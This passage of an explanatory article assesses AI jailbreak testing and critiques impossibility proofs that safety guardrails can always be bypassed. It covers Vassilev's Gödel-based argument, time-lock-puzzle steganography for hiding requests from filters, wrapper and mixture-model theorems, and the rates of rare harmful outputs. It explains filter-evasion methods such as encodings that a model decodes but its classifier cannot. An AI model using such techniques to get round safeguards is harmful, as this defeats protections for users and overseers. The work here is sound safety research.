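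Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks when they ran their attacks on the previous model, GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, AISI's testers had found one in six hours that got past every safeguard. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, but in both, fixed attacks found no universal jailbreak, and that result didn't predict what expert attackers could do.

OpenAI's own tests show that a large computing budget does not remove the problem. It ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks for the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or about 80 years. It then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With the blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded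 on 10% of the tasks, and after further changes it succeeded on none.

That 0% is good evidence that the patch worked, but only against the attack OpenAI had found and defended against. Outside firms had also spent more than a month testing the model, and OpenAI says it addressed everything they reported before launch, but AISI still expected to find more jailbreaks.

### What a clean test does support

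A test that finds no jailbreak supports a lower bound on the effort that one kind of search needs. FAR.AI's test supports the claim that someone who has FAR.AI's software and draws attacks at random from its collection would have to spend more than about $14,200 on average to find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming that the collection contains one. Another kind of search might cost less, and an attacker will choose the cheapest.

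Such a bound can still be useful, because many people who would misuse a model have little money, skill or patience and will give up after trying a few techniques from the internet. FAR.AI's test resembles that behaviour fairly closely, and two of the four models withstood it. But an attacker with a government's resources could easily afford $14,200 and would not search at random.

The bound is more informative when the search is stronger. If experts with AISI's access attacked a model for six months and found no jailbreak, few people could expect to find one in a weekend. This would not prove that none exists, but it would justify much more confidence than any number of random attempts. A developer that reports a clean test should therefore also report who searched, for how long, with what access and what would have counted as a success. A claim of "more than 1,000 hours without a universal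 jailbreak" means little if testers spent most of those hours repeating techniques that the developer had already blocked.

Measuring the effort needed to find a jailbreak also lets people track progress even if no model is perfect. UKTN reports that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. A developer can aim to increase that time further, and outsiders can check whether it succeeds.

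A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. The 448 universal jailbreaks found on Grok 4.5 show that this version could not resist cheap public techniques. FAR.AI built its minimum standard around this difference, so a model that fails lacks safeguards that other companies already use, but one that passes may still be insecure.

A clean result also becomes weaker evidence as developers respond to the test. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report so they could improve their safeguards. If Google or SpaceXAI trains a classifier on those attacks and the next version passes, users will be better protected against the techniques in the report. But that pass will be weaker evidence than Fable 5's was about resistance to other techniques, because the developer will have seen the attacks in advance. Testers therefore have to keep inventing new attacks, and FAR.AI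 says it will revise its own as methods change.

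## The argument from incompleteness that some prompt always gets through

Testing cannot rule out that a model still has a jailbreak. NIST said in June 2026 that Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, had proved mathematically that some prompt can always make an AI system disregard its rules. If that is right, patching can never remove every jailbreak from a model.

The proof first appeared in a December 2025 preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which adapts a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. The peer-reviewed magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the final version (Vassilev, 2026) the following May. News outlets repeated the conclusion, for example Help Net Security in *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

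No one seems to have published a critique of the proof. The objections below come from working through the preprint, as revised in April 2026, and unlike the article, they have not been peer reviewed. Vassilev proves that a checker cannot verify certain statements about forbidden prompts, and then concludes that some forbidden prompts get past the safeguards. The main objection is that this conclusion doesn't follow from what was proved.

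### Gödel's theorem and the length of programs

Mathematicians prove statements from assumptions called axioms. In 1931 Gödel showed that any list of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable, provided that the axioms don't contradict each other and a machine can check the proofs. Adding one of these statements to the axioms makes it provable, but the longer list still leaves other true statements unprovable.

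Vassilev uses a version of the incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, about the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to be nearly as long as the results themselves.

There are only finitely many programs of, say, a million bits or fewer, and each prints at most one string, so infinitely many strings need a longer program. Chaitin showed that for any given system of proof, there is some length for which the system can't prove that any specific string needs a longer program, even though it can prove that such strings exist.

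### The proof

Vassilev starts with a policy on what users may ask, and uses Γ for the set of prompts it forbids. If prompts can have any length, Γ is infinite, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt.

He then introduces a checker C, which takes a statement and a proposed proof and returns 1 if the proof is valid and the statement is true. He also uses "checker" as a general name for guardrails, including classifiers and filters. For a prompt x in Γ and a number n, he defines T as the statement that every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n.

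The proof describes a program that looks for a forbidden prompt for which C can verify T:

1. Take every forbidden prompt and every possible proof up to a certain length.
2. Use C to check whether any of these proofs establishes T for any of these prompts.
3. If one does, print that prompt and stop.
4. Otherwise, increase the length and start again.

Suppose the fixed part of this program takes up 10,000 bits and n is one million. Writing one million in binary takes another 20 bits, so the whole program is 10,020 bits long. If it found a valid proof, it would print x. But then a program of 10,020 bits would have printed a string that supposedly needs more than a million bits, and T would be false. Since C accepts only true statements, the program never finds a proof and searches forever.

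Programs of a million bits or fewer can print only finitely many of the prompts in Γ, so T is nevertheless true for infinitely many of them, and C can't verify it for those. This is Vassilev's Theorem 2, and the argument up to this point is essentially Chaitin's and works. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy" and jailbreak the system.

### Unprovable is not the same as unblocked

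T is about how far a prompt can be compressed, which is a separate question from whether the policy forbids the prompt or a filter blocks it.

Suppose a reader asks the detective publisher's chatbot who the murderer is, and adds a million random letters to the question. Almost certainly, no program of a million bits or fewer can print this prompt, so T is true. By Chaitin's argument, the checker in the example can't prove T. But a filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "murderer" will block this one without any information about the shortest program that prints it.

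Vassilev's main text introduces T with the example that "x is an adversarial prompt" which the policy deems unacceptable, but in his proof T is the statement about program length. A proof that no checker can always verify the statement about adversarial prompts would come closer to a result about jailbreaks.

Even if it were impossible to prove whether x is forbidden, x would not necessarily get through. A filter that allows everything it can't prove forbidden would let x through, but one that blocks everything it can't prove harmless would stop it. The safety classifiers that developers use rely on scores, not proofs.

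Another problem is that Vassilev defines Γ as the prompts that the policy deems unacceptable "and blocks". Taken literally, this means that the safeguards block every prompt the theorem is about, so none of those prompts is a jailbreak. He more likely means the prompts that the safeguards are supposed to block. But the search program has to go through all the forbidden prompts up to a given length, so it must be able to tell which prompts are forbidden. A developer could use that part of the program as a perfect filter.

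The proof can avoid this problem if the program searches through all prompts instead of only the forbidden ones. The contradiction arises in the same way, and C still can't verify T for any prompt. Vassilev similarly drops the restriction to forbidden prompts in his Theorem 4 and concludes that there are truths no AI system can prove. This is a more natural use of Chaitin's argument, which applies equally well to any string, whether or not it is a forbidden prompt.

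### Two filters that nothing gets past

A chatbot whose only guardrail is to refuse every question is a counterexample to the claim that Theorem 2 implies a jailbreak. The theorem applies to this chatbot, since infinitely many forbidden prompts still have the unprovable property T, but no prompt will make it reveal the murderer.

The publisher could also make a somewhat useful chatbot by storing editor-checked answers to 50 questions, such as when the next novel comes out. The chatbot returns the stored answer if a reader's question exactly matches one on the list, and refuses otherwise. It must refuse an unlimited number of prompts, but a short program can recognise them all, so a reader can only get a refusal or one of the 50 checked answers.

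These examples contradict the claim as NIST quotes it, that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts. Vassilev could reply that nobody wants such chatbots and that he means general-purpose models. The claim may well be true of those models. But his proof doesn't rely on the model being useful, so it can't explain why a useful model would have a jailbreak when the 50-question chatbot has none.

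The preprint also contains an informal argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. Guardrails are a finite set of rules, and language is endlessly ambiguous, so attackers have practically limitless ways to hide what they want. The finite number of rules is not the obstacle, because one rule can cover infinitely many cases. For example, checking the last digit is enough to tell whether a whole number of any length is even.

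Ambiguity is a better reason to expect mistakes, and it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem. Vassilev gives the example of a request to show how people break the encryption banks use, which could be about history, academic cryptography or an actual attack. The same dual-use problem makes Anthropic's classifiers block legitimate work.

### The version for real models

Theorem 2 assumes that prompts can have any length, but real models have a context window, which limits how much text they can process at once. Vassilev's Theorem 3 is meant to cover these models. The limit means there are only finitely many forbidden prompts, though far too many to test, and he considers two cases.

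In one case, programs of length n or less can print every forbidden prompt, so T is false for all of these prompts. Vassilev reasons that C can't verify T, so the theorem holds. But the theorem is that there is a truth the checker can't verify, and since T is false here, C is working correctly when it rejects T.

In the other case, some forbidden prompt needs a program longer than n, and the proof continues as before, provided n is larger than the length of the search program. n can be as large as the proof needs if prompts can be any length, but not if a context window limits them. A program can always print a prompt by containing its whole text, so no prompt needs a program much longer than itself.

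By Vassilev's estimate of four characters per token, a context window of a million tokens holds about four million characters, or 32 million bits at eight bits per character. The search program has to include the checker, so if the checker is a safety classifier with a billion eight-bit parameters, the search program is about eight billion bits long, and n must be larger still. But a program of little more than 32 million bits can output any prompt that fits in the window, so T is false for all of them and this case never occurs. The argument might still work for a much smaller checker, such as a list of rules, but it would again show only that the checker can't prove how compressible a prompt is.

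No theorem of this kind can rule out a perfect filter for a finite set of prompts, because once somebody has fixed which prompts are forbidden, a complete list of them is a perfect filter. Nobody could write such a list for a real model, but the obstacle is only practical. Vassilev assumes that a policy has far fewer rules than there are potentially adversarial prompts. This doesn't limit how many prompts the rules can cover, just as a single rule can cover every even number.

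It is unclear whether the article in *IEEE Security & Privacy* fixes any of this. The preprint's abstract described the work as an extension of Gödel's theorem. In the published abstract, Vassilev leaves Gödel out but still claims to establish "information-theoretic limitations" on how robust AI security can be. NIST's summary, released a few weeks later, again presents the proof as an application of Gödel's logic. Neither the published abstract nor the summary adds a step leading from an unprovable statement to a successful jailbreak.

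### What a perfect output filter would require

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a preliminary technical report by Amer, Kinczel and Long (November 2026), proves a theorem that states its conditions more fully. The theorem covers when a filter on a model's outputs can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite string, such a filter exists exactly when the policy on what is forbidden is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine for every output whether it is forbidden.

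A program can check any output for a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it would ever perform a harmful action. An algorithm that could do so could also decide whether any program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed to be impossible.

For an undecidable policy, every filter is wrong about infinitely many outputs, but the developer can choose the direction of the mistakes. A filter that never blocks a permitted output must let infinitely many forbidden ones through. This is the closest the theorem of Amer and colleagues comes to Vassilev's conclusion, and it requires a filter with no false positives. Developers don't aim for that, as Anthropic's safety margin shows. A filter can instead block every forbidden output, in the extreme case by refusing everything, but it will then also block infinitely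 many permitted ones.

Amer and colleagues note that their theorem counts strings and doesn't measure how often a filter will make mistakes in ordinary use. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists even for an undecidable policy, although no general method can construct one for every maximum length. They also show that some harmful actions are easier to stop than to predict. If someone can list the actions in advance, and a monitor can observe and stop everything a running program does, the monitor can prevent exactly those actions.

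### The finite-rulebook theorem

In the same month, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studied AI agents that write programs. A gatekeeper reads each program and decides whether it may run. The program must never perform one forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle describes as opening a safe. The gatekeeper may approve a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

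Dangerous programs are easier to identify than harmless ones. If a program opens the safe, the gatekeeper can run a copy in isolation and will eventually see it happen. But if a program hasn't opened the safe after a million steps, it may still do so on the next one.

A program could check each even number from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, there is no such number. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The program is probably harmless, but a gatekeeper that requires proof can't approve it until someone proves Goldbach's conjecture.

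Proving the conjecture would settle the question for that one program, but Pérez-Acle shows that any rulebook that never approves a dangerous program also fails to approve some harmless one. One example is a program that searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, opens the safe if it finds any, and otherwise does nothing. If the rulebook approved this program, the program would open the safe. A rulebook that never approves dangerous programs therefore can't approve it, so the program never opens the safe and is harmless. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook.

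Vassilev's proof also uses a short program to show what a checker can't do. But the behavior of Pérez-Acle's program is exactly what the gatekeeper is supposed to judge, so his conclusion follows from the proof. The consequences also differ. Under Pérez-Acle's theorem, a gatekeeper can still keep out every dangerous program by refusing any it can't certify, though it will turn away some harmless ones too.

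Some rules are harder to check, such as the rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. We can't always confirm that a program obeys this rule or that it breaks it. Two copies of the program with different secrets may have published the same text so far but differ later. If one copy has published less than the other, it may have stopped or may just be slow.

A time limit makes all these questions answerable, because the gatekeeper can run each program until time is up. But any checker that is always right needs nearly the full time limit for some programs. A gatekeeper can also approve only the types of program it can check. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, for instance, admits only the extension programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. The publisher's list of 50 questions works the same way.

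Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among those he could classify as safe or unsafe, running each for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one. Programs that defeat a checker are therefore rare in a random sample, but someone who knows the checker can write one on purpose. For the same reason, a model that passes a jailbreak test may still fail against attackers who adapt to its defenses. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to chatbots, because it depends on a precisely defined event, opening the safe, and "harmful" has no such definition.

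### Advice that doesn't need the proof

NIST passes on three recommendations from Vassilev. Red teams should search constantly for new adversarial prompts, developers should keep updating guardrails against what the red teams find, and organisations should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding new jailbreaks take more resources than attackers have. Vassilev says that finding and exploiting unknown flaws in ordinary software has often taken a government's resources, but he warns that the richness of human language gives attackers of AI systems far more ways to hide their intent.

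This is sensible advice, and the evidence for it comes from experiments. The UK testers repeatedly succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so it makes sense to keep looking for jailbreaks, and the Rapid Response results justify continuing to update the defenses.

Even if the proof were correct, it could not have shown either of these things, because it would apply equally to a model that anyone can jailbreak in a minute and to one that has resisted experts for a year. It would also still apply after every patch. Vassilev writes only that updating the policy with newly discovered prompts "may be effective". How effective it is, and whether it is worth doing, depends on how much harder each patch makes the next attack.

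## The arguments from cryptography and from continuity

Vassilev's proof concerns what a checker can prove about a prompt, and doesn't show that any prompt gets through. Other impossibility arguments address whether a safeguard stops a prompt. One, from July 2025, uses cryptography to hide a request from a filter. Another, from April 2026, uses continuity to limit what a defence can achieve by rewriting prompts. A third, from 2023, uses probabilities to argue that a long enough prompt can bring out behaviour that a model rarely shows. Each conclusion follows from its assumptions, so whether it applies in practice depends on how well those assumptions fit the models people use.

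### A request that the filter has no time to read

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studied filters that are separate from the model, as most safety classifiers are. The developer may train the filter by trying prompts on the model, but in use the filter has no access to the model's internals and runs much faster than the model. It must also let nearly all harmless prompts through, which rules out a filter that refuses everything.

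The condition about speed is realistic, because a filter as large as the model would be expensive and would keep users waiting. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

Suppose the detective publisher hires a checker who has five seconds for each question, while the chatbot can think for an hour. If a reader can send a message that takes an hour to decipher, the checker has to decide whether to allow it without knowing what it says.

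Cryptographers have been able to write such messages since 1996, when Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced time-lock puzzles. The sender can make a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computing time to solve it, and using many computers at once doesn't help.

Their puzzle works by repeated squaring. For example, a solver might start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder on division by 77 after each step. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2^1024, and Euler's theorem lets the maker replace the exponent with its remainder on division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16.

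In a real puzzle, the number in place of 77 has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a fast way to find its two factors. Everyone except the maker therefore has to do all the squarings, and the maker decides how many. The solution is the key to an encrypted message.

Ball and colleagues showed how to hide an encrypted message in an ordinary-looking prompt, so that a filter can't simply reject it as gibberish. A program that writes text chooses randomly between plausible next words, and the encrypted message can take the place of the random numbers behind those choices. A model built for the purpose can work back from the wording to the numbers, solve the puzzle and read the request. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish those numbers from random ones, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one either.

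Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way to write harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish them from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning that some problems can't be solved in less than a certain time. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers have several candidates. A large quantum computer would break the candidate from 1996, though probably not some of the newer ones.

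Two more theorems cover much stronger filters, including any that can't break ordinary encryption. But they assume the model collaborates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that attackers can use to encrypt their requests. Another theorem extends the main result to filters that edit suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them, provided the hidden message can survive the edits.

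### Hiding the harm in the answer

In the main theorem, the model answers the hidden request openly, so an output filter might still catch the answer. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about output filters, in which the harmful content in the answer is hidden too.

They show that for every model there is another of similar speed, and a measure of harm, for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The measure of harm represents what an answer eventually causes in the world, and working it out can take far longer than the filter can run. For example, the publisher's chatbot might answer a question about a publication date in a sentence whose choice of words encodes the murderer's name.

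This theorem is less useful to an attacker than it may seem. To defeat every efficient filter, the proof makes the time needed to unlock the name exponential in the model's running time, which is longer than any real reader could wait. If the lock took less time to open, a reader could recover the name, but so could a filter that ran for as long as the reader.

### What the filtering theorems leave open

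The theorems establish that models exist for which no fast outside filter works, but not that Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is such a model. The model in the proof has a mode in which it searches its prompts for hidden messages. A model without that mode would just answer the innocent question it appeared to have received.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a "contrived" way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016, attackers used a seemingly far-fetched flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain to steal over $60 million. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the work, adds that an outside body with no access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model, so a single counterexample is enough to rule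 that out. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on one universal filter, but it has less force against a developer that builds a classifier for its own model and can study how that model behaves.

The hidden message must also be one the model would act on if it were sent openly. If safety training makes the model refuse the plain request, the attacker still needs a jailbreak that overcomes the refusal, and the theorem only shows how to get that jailbreak past the filter.

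The main theorem also does not show that a filter as strong as the model must fail. If the publisher's checker also had an hour, it could decipher the message. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) express the gap by giving the model t steps and the filter t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.5 and the model takes a trillion steps, the filter takes a million. If ε is 0.9, the filter takes about 63 billion, or a sixteenth of the model's total. The puzzle determines how much weaker than the model a filter must be for the theorem to apply.

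Ball and colleagues conclude that effective filtering needs access to the model's internals and about as much computing power as the model, and that safety must receive as many resources as capability. The first claim goes a little beyond the theorem, which doesn't show that this much would be enough. The second goes well beyond it, because the theorem compares running times on a prompt, and a company's safety budget pays for many other things.

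Access to the model's internals is the more promising way around this problem. Once the model in the proof has solved the puzzle, it holds the request in plain form, so a monitor reading its internal activity at that point has nothing to decipher. Anthropic's newer safeguards include a probe of this kind, so they are not purely external filters. The probe might still fail to detect a harmful request, but these theorems give no reason to think it must.

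The result shows that no fast outside filter can come with a guarantee for every possible model. It does not show that every filtered model has a jailbreak, though popular accounts make it sound broader. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology, which is correct only in the narrower sense.

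The gap between filter and model does matter in practice, however. Quanta Magazine also describes a later experiment, led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley, that got forbidden answers out of several commercial systems by using simple encodings that the models could decode but their filters could not. In small-scale tests, Ball and colleagues likewise found that encoding usually helped prompts get past two small public classifiers. A developer can patch a known encoding by training its classifier on examples, but it will have to keep doing this as long as the model can decode things that the classifier can't.

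### The Defense Trilemma

A defence can also rewrite a dangerous prompt into a safe one before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) calls such a defence a wrapper. The paper is about prompt injection, but its theorem doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt, so it applies equally to jailbreaks.

They give every prompt x a danger score f(x) and count it as safe if the score is below a threshold τ. The wrapper D turns x into D(x), and they consider three properties it might have:

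- It is continuous if similar prompts always receive similar rewrites, with no sudden jumps.
- It preserves usefulness if it leaves every safe prompt as it is, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- It is complete if every rewritten prompt is safe, so f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

The theorem is that no wrapper can have all three properties. It assumes that the danger score is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it is in one piece.

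In the simplest case, each point on a line from 0 to 1 is a prompt, and its position is its danger score. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. A continuous wrapper can't jump, so it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the wrapper isn't complete.

This failure can be very small. Suppose the wrapper reflects every prompt above 0.5 across that threshold, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 0.9 becomes 0.1. This wrapper is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged, and fails only on the prompt at exactly 0.5. The failure is harmless if a prompt with that score does no harm, and Bhatt and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold so that this is the case. Anthropic's safety margin follows similar reasoning, but it means refusing more legitimate requests.

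They also prove that a whole region of prompts can remain unsafe, but only under the further condition that the danger rises much faster beyond the threshold than it changes along the path on which the wrapper moves prompts. The reflecting wrapper doesn't meet this condition, because it moves prompts straight towards safety. The result mostly applies to wrappers that move prompts in directions that hardly make them safer.

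The paper's own experiment fits this reading. Bhatt and colleagues mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour by how indirect a prompt's request was and how much authority the prompt claimed. They filled 82 cells of the map, 66 of them unsafe, and calculated how different wrappers would change them. One wrapper moved each point almost at right angles to the direction in which danger falls fastest. On a smoothed version of the map, it left 68 cells unsafe, and the theorem had predicted three of these.

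They then tried wrappers that could jump. As they allowed longer jumps, the number of unsafe cells fell from 55 to zero. This shows how much the argument depends on continuity, but the calculations only moved points on a map, and turning a real prompt into a safe one that still makes sense is harder.

### Do prompts form a continuous space?

Continuity suits a number line better than text, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens and there is nothing halfway between "Who is the murderer?" and "Who is the gardener?". If prompts are separate points, their space isn't connected and the theorem doesn't apply. Bhatt and colleagues themselves give a counterexample with two separate prompts, one safe and one unsafe. A wrapper that turns both into the safe one satisfies all three conditions.

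One of their answers is to fill in the gaps between prompts. For any finite set of prompts, some continuous function always passes through all the danger scores, and the theorem holds for that function. But the point where the wrapper fails may lie in one of the gaps, where nobody could type a prompt. In the example of the line, if real prompts existed only at 0.4 and 0.6, the unavoidable failure at 0.5 would affect nobody.

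Their other answer is a theorem about finite sets, which doesn't require continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts alone and makes every prompt safe, it must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. This is true but isn't much of an obstacle. A publisher that replaces every attempt to learn the murderer's name with "Please recommend a novel" merges thousands of prompts into one, which is presumably what it wants. Bhatt and colleagues agree that merging prompts is how such a defence works, not a defect in it. They identify one drawback, which is that the model can no longer distinguish an attack from a harmless question, so any logging of attacks has to happen before the rewrite.

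A wrapper that is both complete and useful can therefore exist for actual text. But to build one, developers would need to know which prompts are unsafe, which is the problem they already face.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This makes a mistake in the deduction very unlikely, but Lean can't check whether prompts resemble points on a line. The paper excludes safety training, filters on answers, human review, and classifiers that reject prompts from its scope. A classifier that blocks everything above a threshold is designed to jump from letting a prompt through to refusing it, so the theorem doesn't cover the classifiers in front of Fable 5.

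### The 2023 result on rare behaviours

The best-known earlier argument of this kind is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). According to the abstract, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompts can bring it out, with a probability that increases with prompt length. The theorem itself needs stronger assumptions than a nonzero chance. As worded in the abstract, the claim would seem to apply to every behaviour of every model, because language models normally give every possible continuation at least a tiny probability.

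It treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, which has a small initial weight α. The ill-behaved component must behave badly on average after any prompt. The two must also remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence typical of the ill-behaved component provides, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence β for it. The model must also shift the components' weights according to the prompt's evidence about which one is writing.

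Suppose the publisher's chatbot has a gossiping component that starts with odds of one to a billion, and each gossipy sentence in the prompt multiplies those odds by 1,000. After three sentences the odds are even, and after four they are 1,000 to one in favour of gossip. If the publisher retrains the chatbot until the starting odds are one to a trillion, a reader needs only one more sentence to reach the same odds as before.

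In general, a prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences is enough, where ε measures how close the model must come to the ill-behaved component's average behaviour. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer lengthens the required prompt only slightly. Other precautions also lengthen it without making the attack impossible. If the publisher generates 1,000 answers and always shows the best-behaved one, the reader in the example again needs just one more sentence. A protective system prompt helps more, because the required length grows in proportion to the system prompt's length.

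Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, using a version they had trained to behave badly to stand in for the ill-behaved component. The original model stopped being agreeable after about three sentences, as they had predicted. They also found signs that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out, which would partly cancel the benefit, though they leave this as a conjecture. The experiment shows that the mechanism can occur in a real model, but the model is old and the tests covered personality traits and political opinions, not dangerous knowledge.

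The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a model is a mixture. A chatbot that ignored whatever readers typed and named the murderer in one answer in a million, chosen at random, would have a positive probability of misbehaving, but no prompt of any length would raise it. The theorem doesn't apply to this chatbot because it has no persistently ill-behaved component for a prompt to bring out. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that can disregard suspicious sentences, or one that starts to misbehave and then recovers. Wolf and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that a model learns from many sources, some of them badly behaved, and can imitate each. That makes the mixture plausible as an approximation, but they agree that more research is needed on how well real models fit it.

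They also note that a limit on prompt length can block the attack if the attack needs a longer prompt, but a limit of three or four sentences would make most models useless. They are more hopeful about methods that steer a model's internal activity while it is answering, which their theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't cover a separate classifier that rejects the prompt.

The table sets out the three arguments. Its last column lists ways to avoid each proof's assumptions, but none of them is guaranteed to stop every jailbreak.

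| Argument | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues, on prompt filters | Time-lock puzzles exist; the filter is outside the model and much faster than it | For some models, no such filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones | A filter with computing power similar to the model's, or one that reads its internal activity |
| Bhatt and colleagues, on wrappers | Prompts form a connected space; the wrapper is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged | At least one prompt stays at the danger threshold | Blocking prompts instead of rewriting them smoothly, checking answers, or a threshold at which borderline prompts are harmless |
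| Wolf and colleagues, on rare behaviours | The model is a mixture with a distinguishable component that always behaves badly, and the prompt shifts the weights | A long enough prompt brings out the bad behaviour, however rare it was | Short prompts, control of the model's internal activity, or a separate classifier |

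## How many users turn a rare failure into an expected one

The impossibility proofs concern whether a jailbreak exists, not whether anyone will find it. A simpler argument suggests that somebody will. Even if attempts to jailbreak a public model almost never work, people may make so many of them that one succeeds. The argument has three steps:

1. Each attempt to get a forbidden answer has the same chance p of succeeding, and p is greater than zero.
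2. People make n attempts, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others.
3. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n, which gets closer to 100% as n grows.

One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table assumes that each attempt to get the murderer's name from the detective publisher's chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of success.

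| Attempts (n) | Chance of at least one success | Expected number of successes (np) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |

The rule of three uses the same formula in reverse, to calculate an upper limit on p from a run of failures.

### The chance of a success and the expected number

The expected number of successes, np, is an average. If a million people try the chatbot every day, it will give the name away about once a day on average. But on 37% of days nobody will get it, on another 37% one person will, on 18% two people will, and on the remaining 8% three or more will.

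People often confuse np with the chance of at least one success. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gets a million queries a day and answers each harmfully with a probability of one in a million. They approximate the chance of at least one harmful answer a day as np, which is 1, but the correct value is 63%. The approximation is good only when np is far below 1.

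The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing*, similarly writes that if each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who makes Q attempts succeeds with a probability of around Q times p. For 3,000 attempts at one in 1,000 each, that would be 300%, while the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^Q, gives 95%. The correction doesn't change his conclusion that a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts gives little protection against someone who makes a few thousand. He therefore argues that developers should make security claims about whole campaigns of attempts, not single prompts.

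Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day. If a billion of those queries each had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a forbidden answer, the models would give about 1,000 such answers a day. To keep the chance of even one such answer in a day below 5%, p would have to be under about one in 20 billion. But n should count only the queries that could lead to the forbidden answer, and most people use chatbots for ordinary tasks, such as getting help with an email.

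Testing before release will usually miss very rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts after release would contain about 100.

### How often a single prompt succeeds

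A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the forbidden behaviour when the model answers it once. This probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1 because a language model normally chooses each token partly at random. The same prompt may get 999 refusals and one forbidden answer.

Angell and colleagues measured this on five small open-weight models. They collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, without using any jailbreak. For comparison, they collected one answer to each request with the model always choosing the most likely next token. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful.

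| Model | Requests answered harmfully in the single answer | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Many requests that looked safe after one answer therefore had a small chance of getting a harmful one. But Olmo-3-7B never gave a harmful answer to 82% of the requests, so repeating a request doesn't always work, at least not within 10,000 tries.

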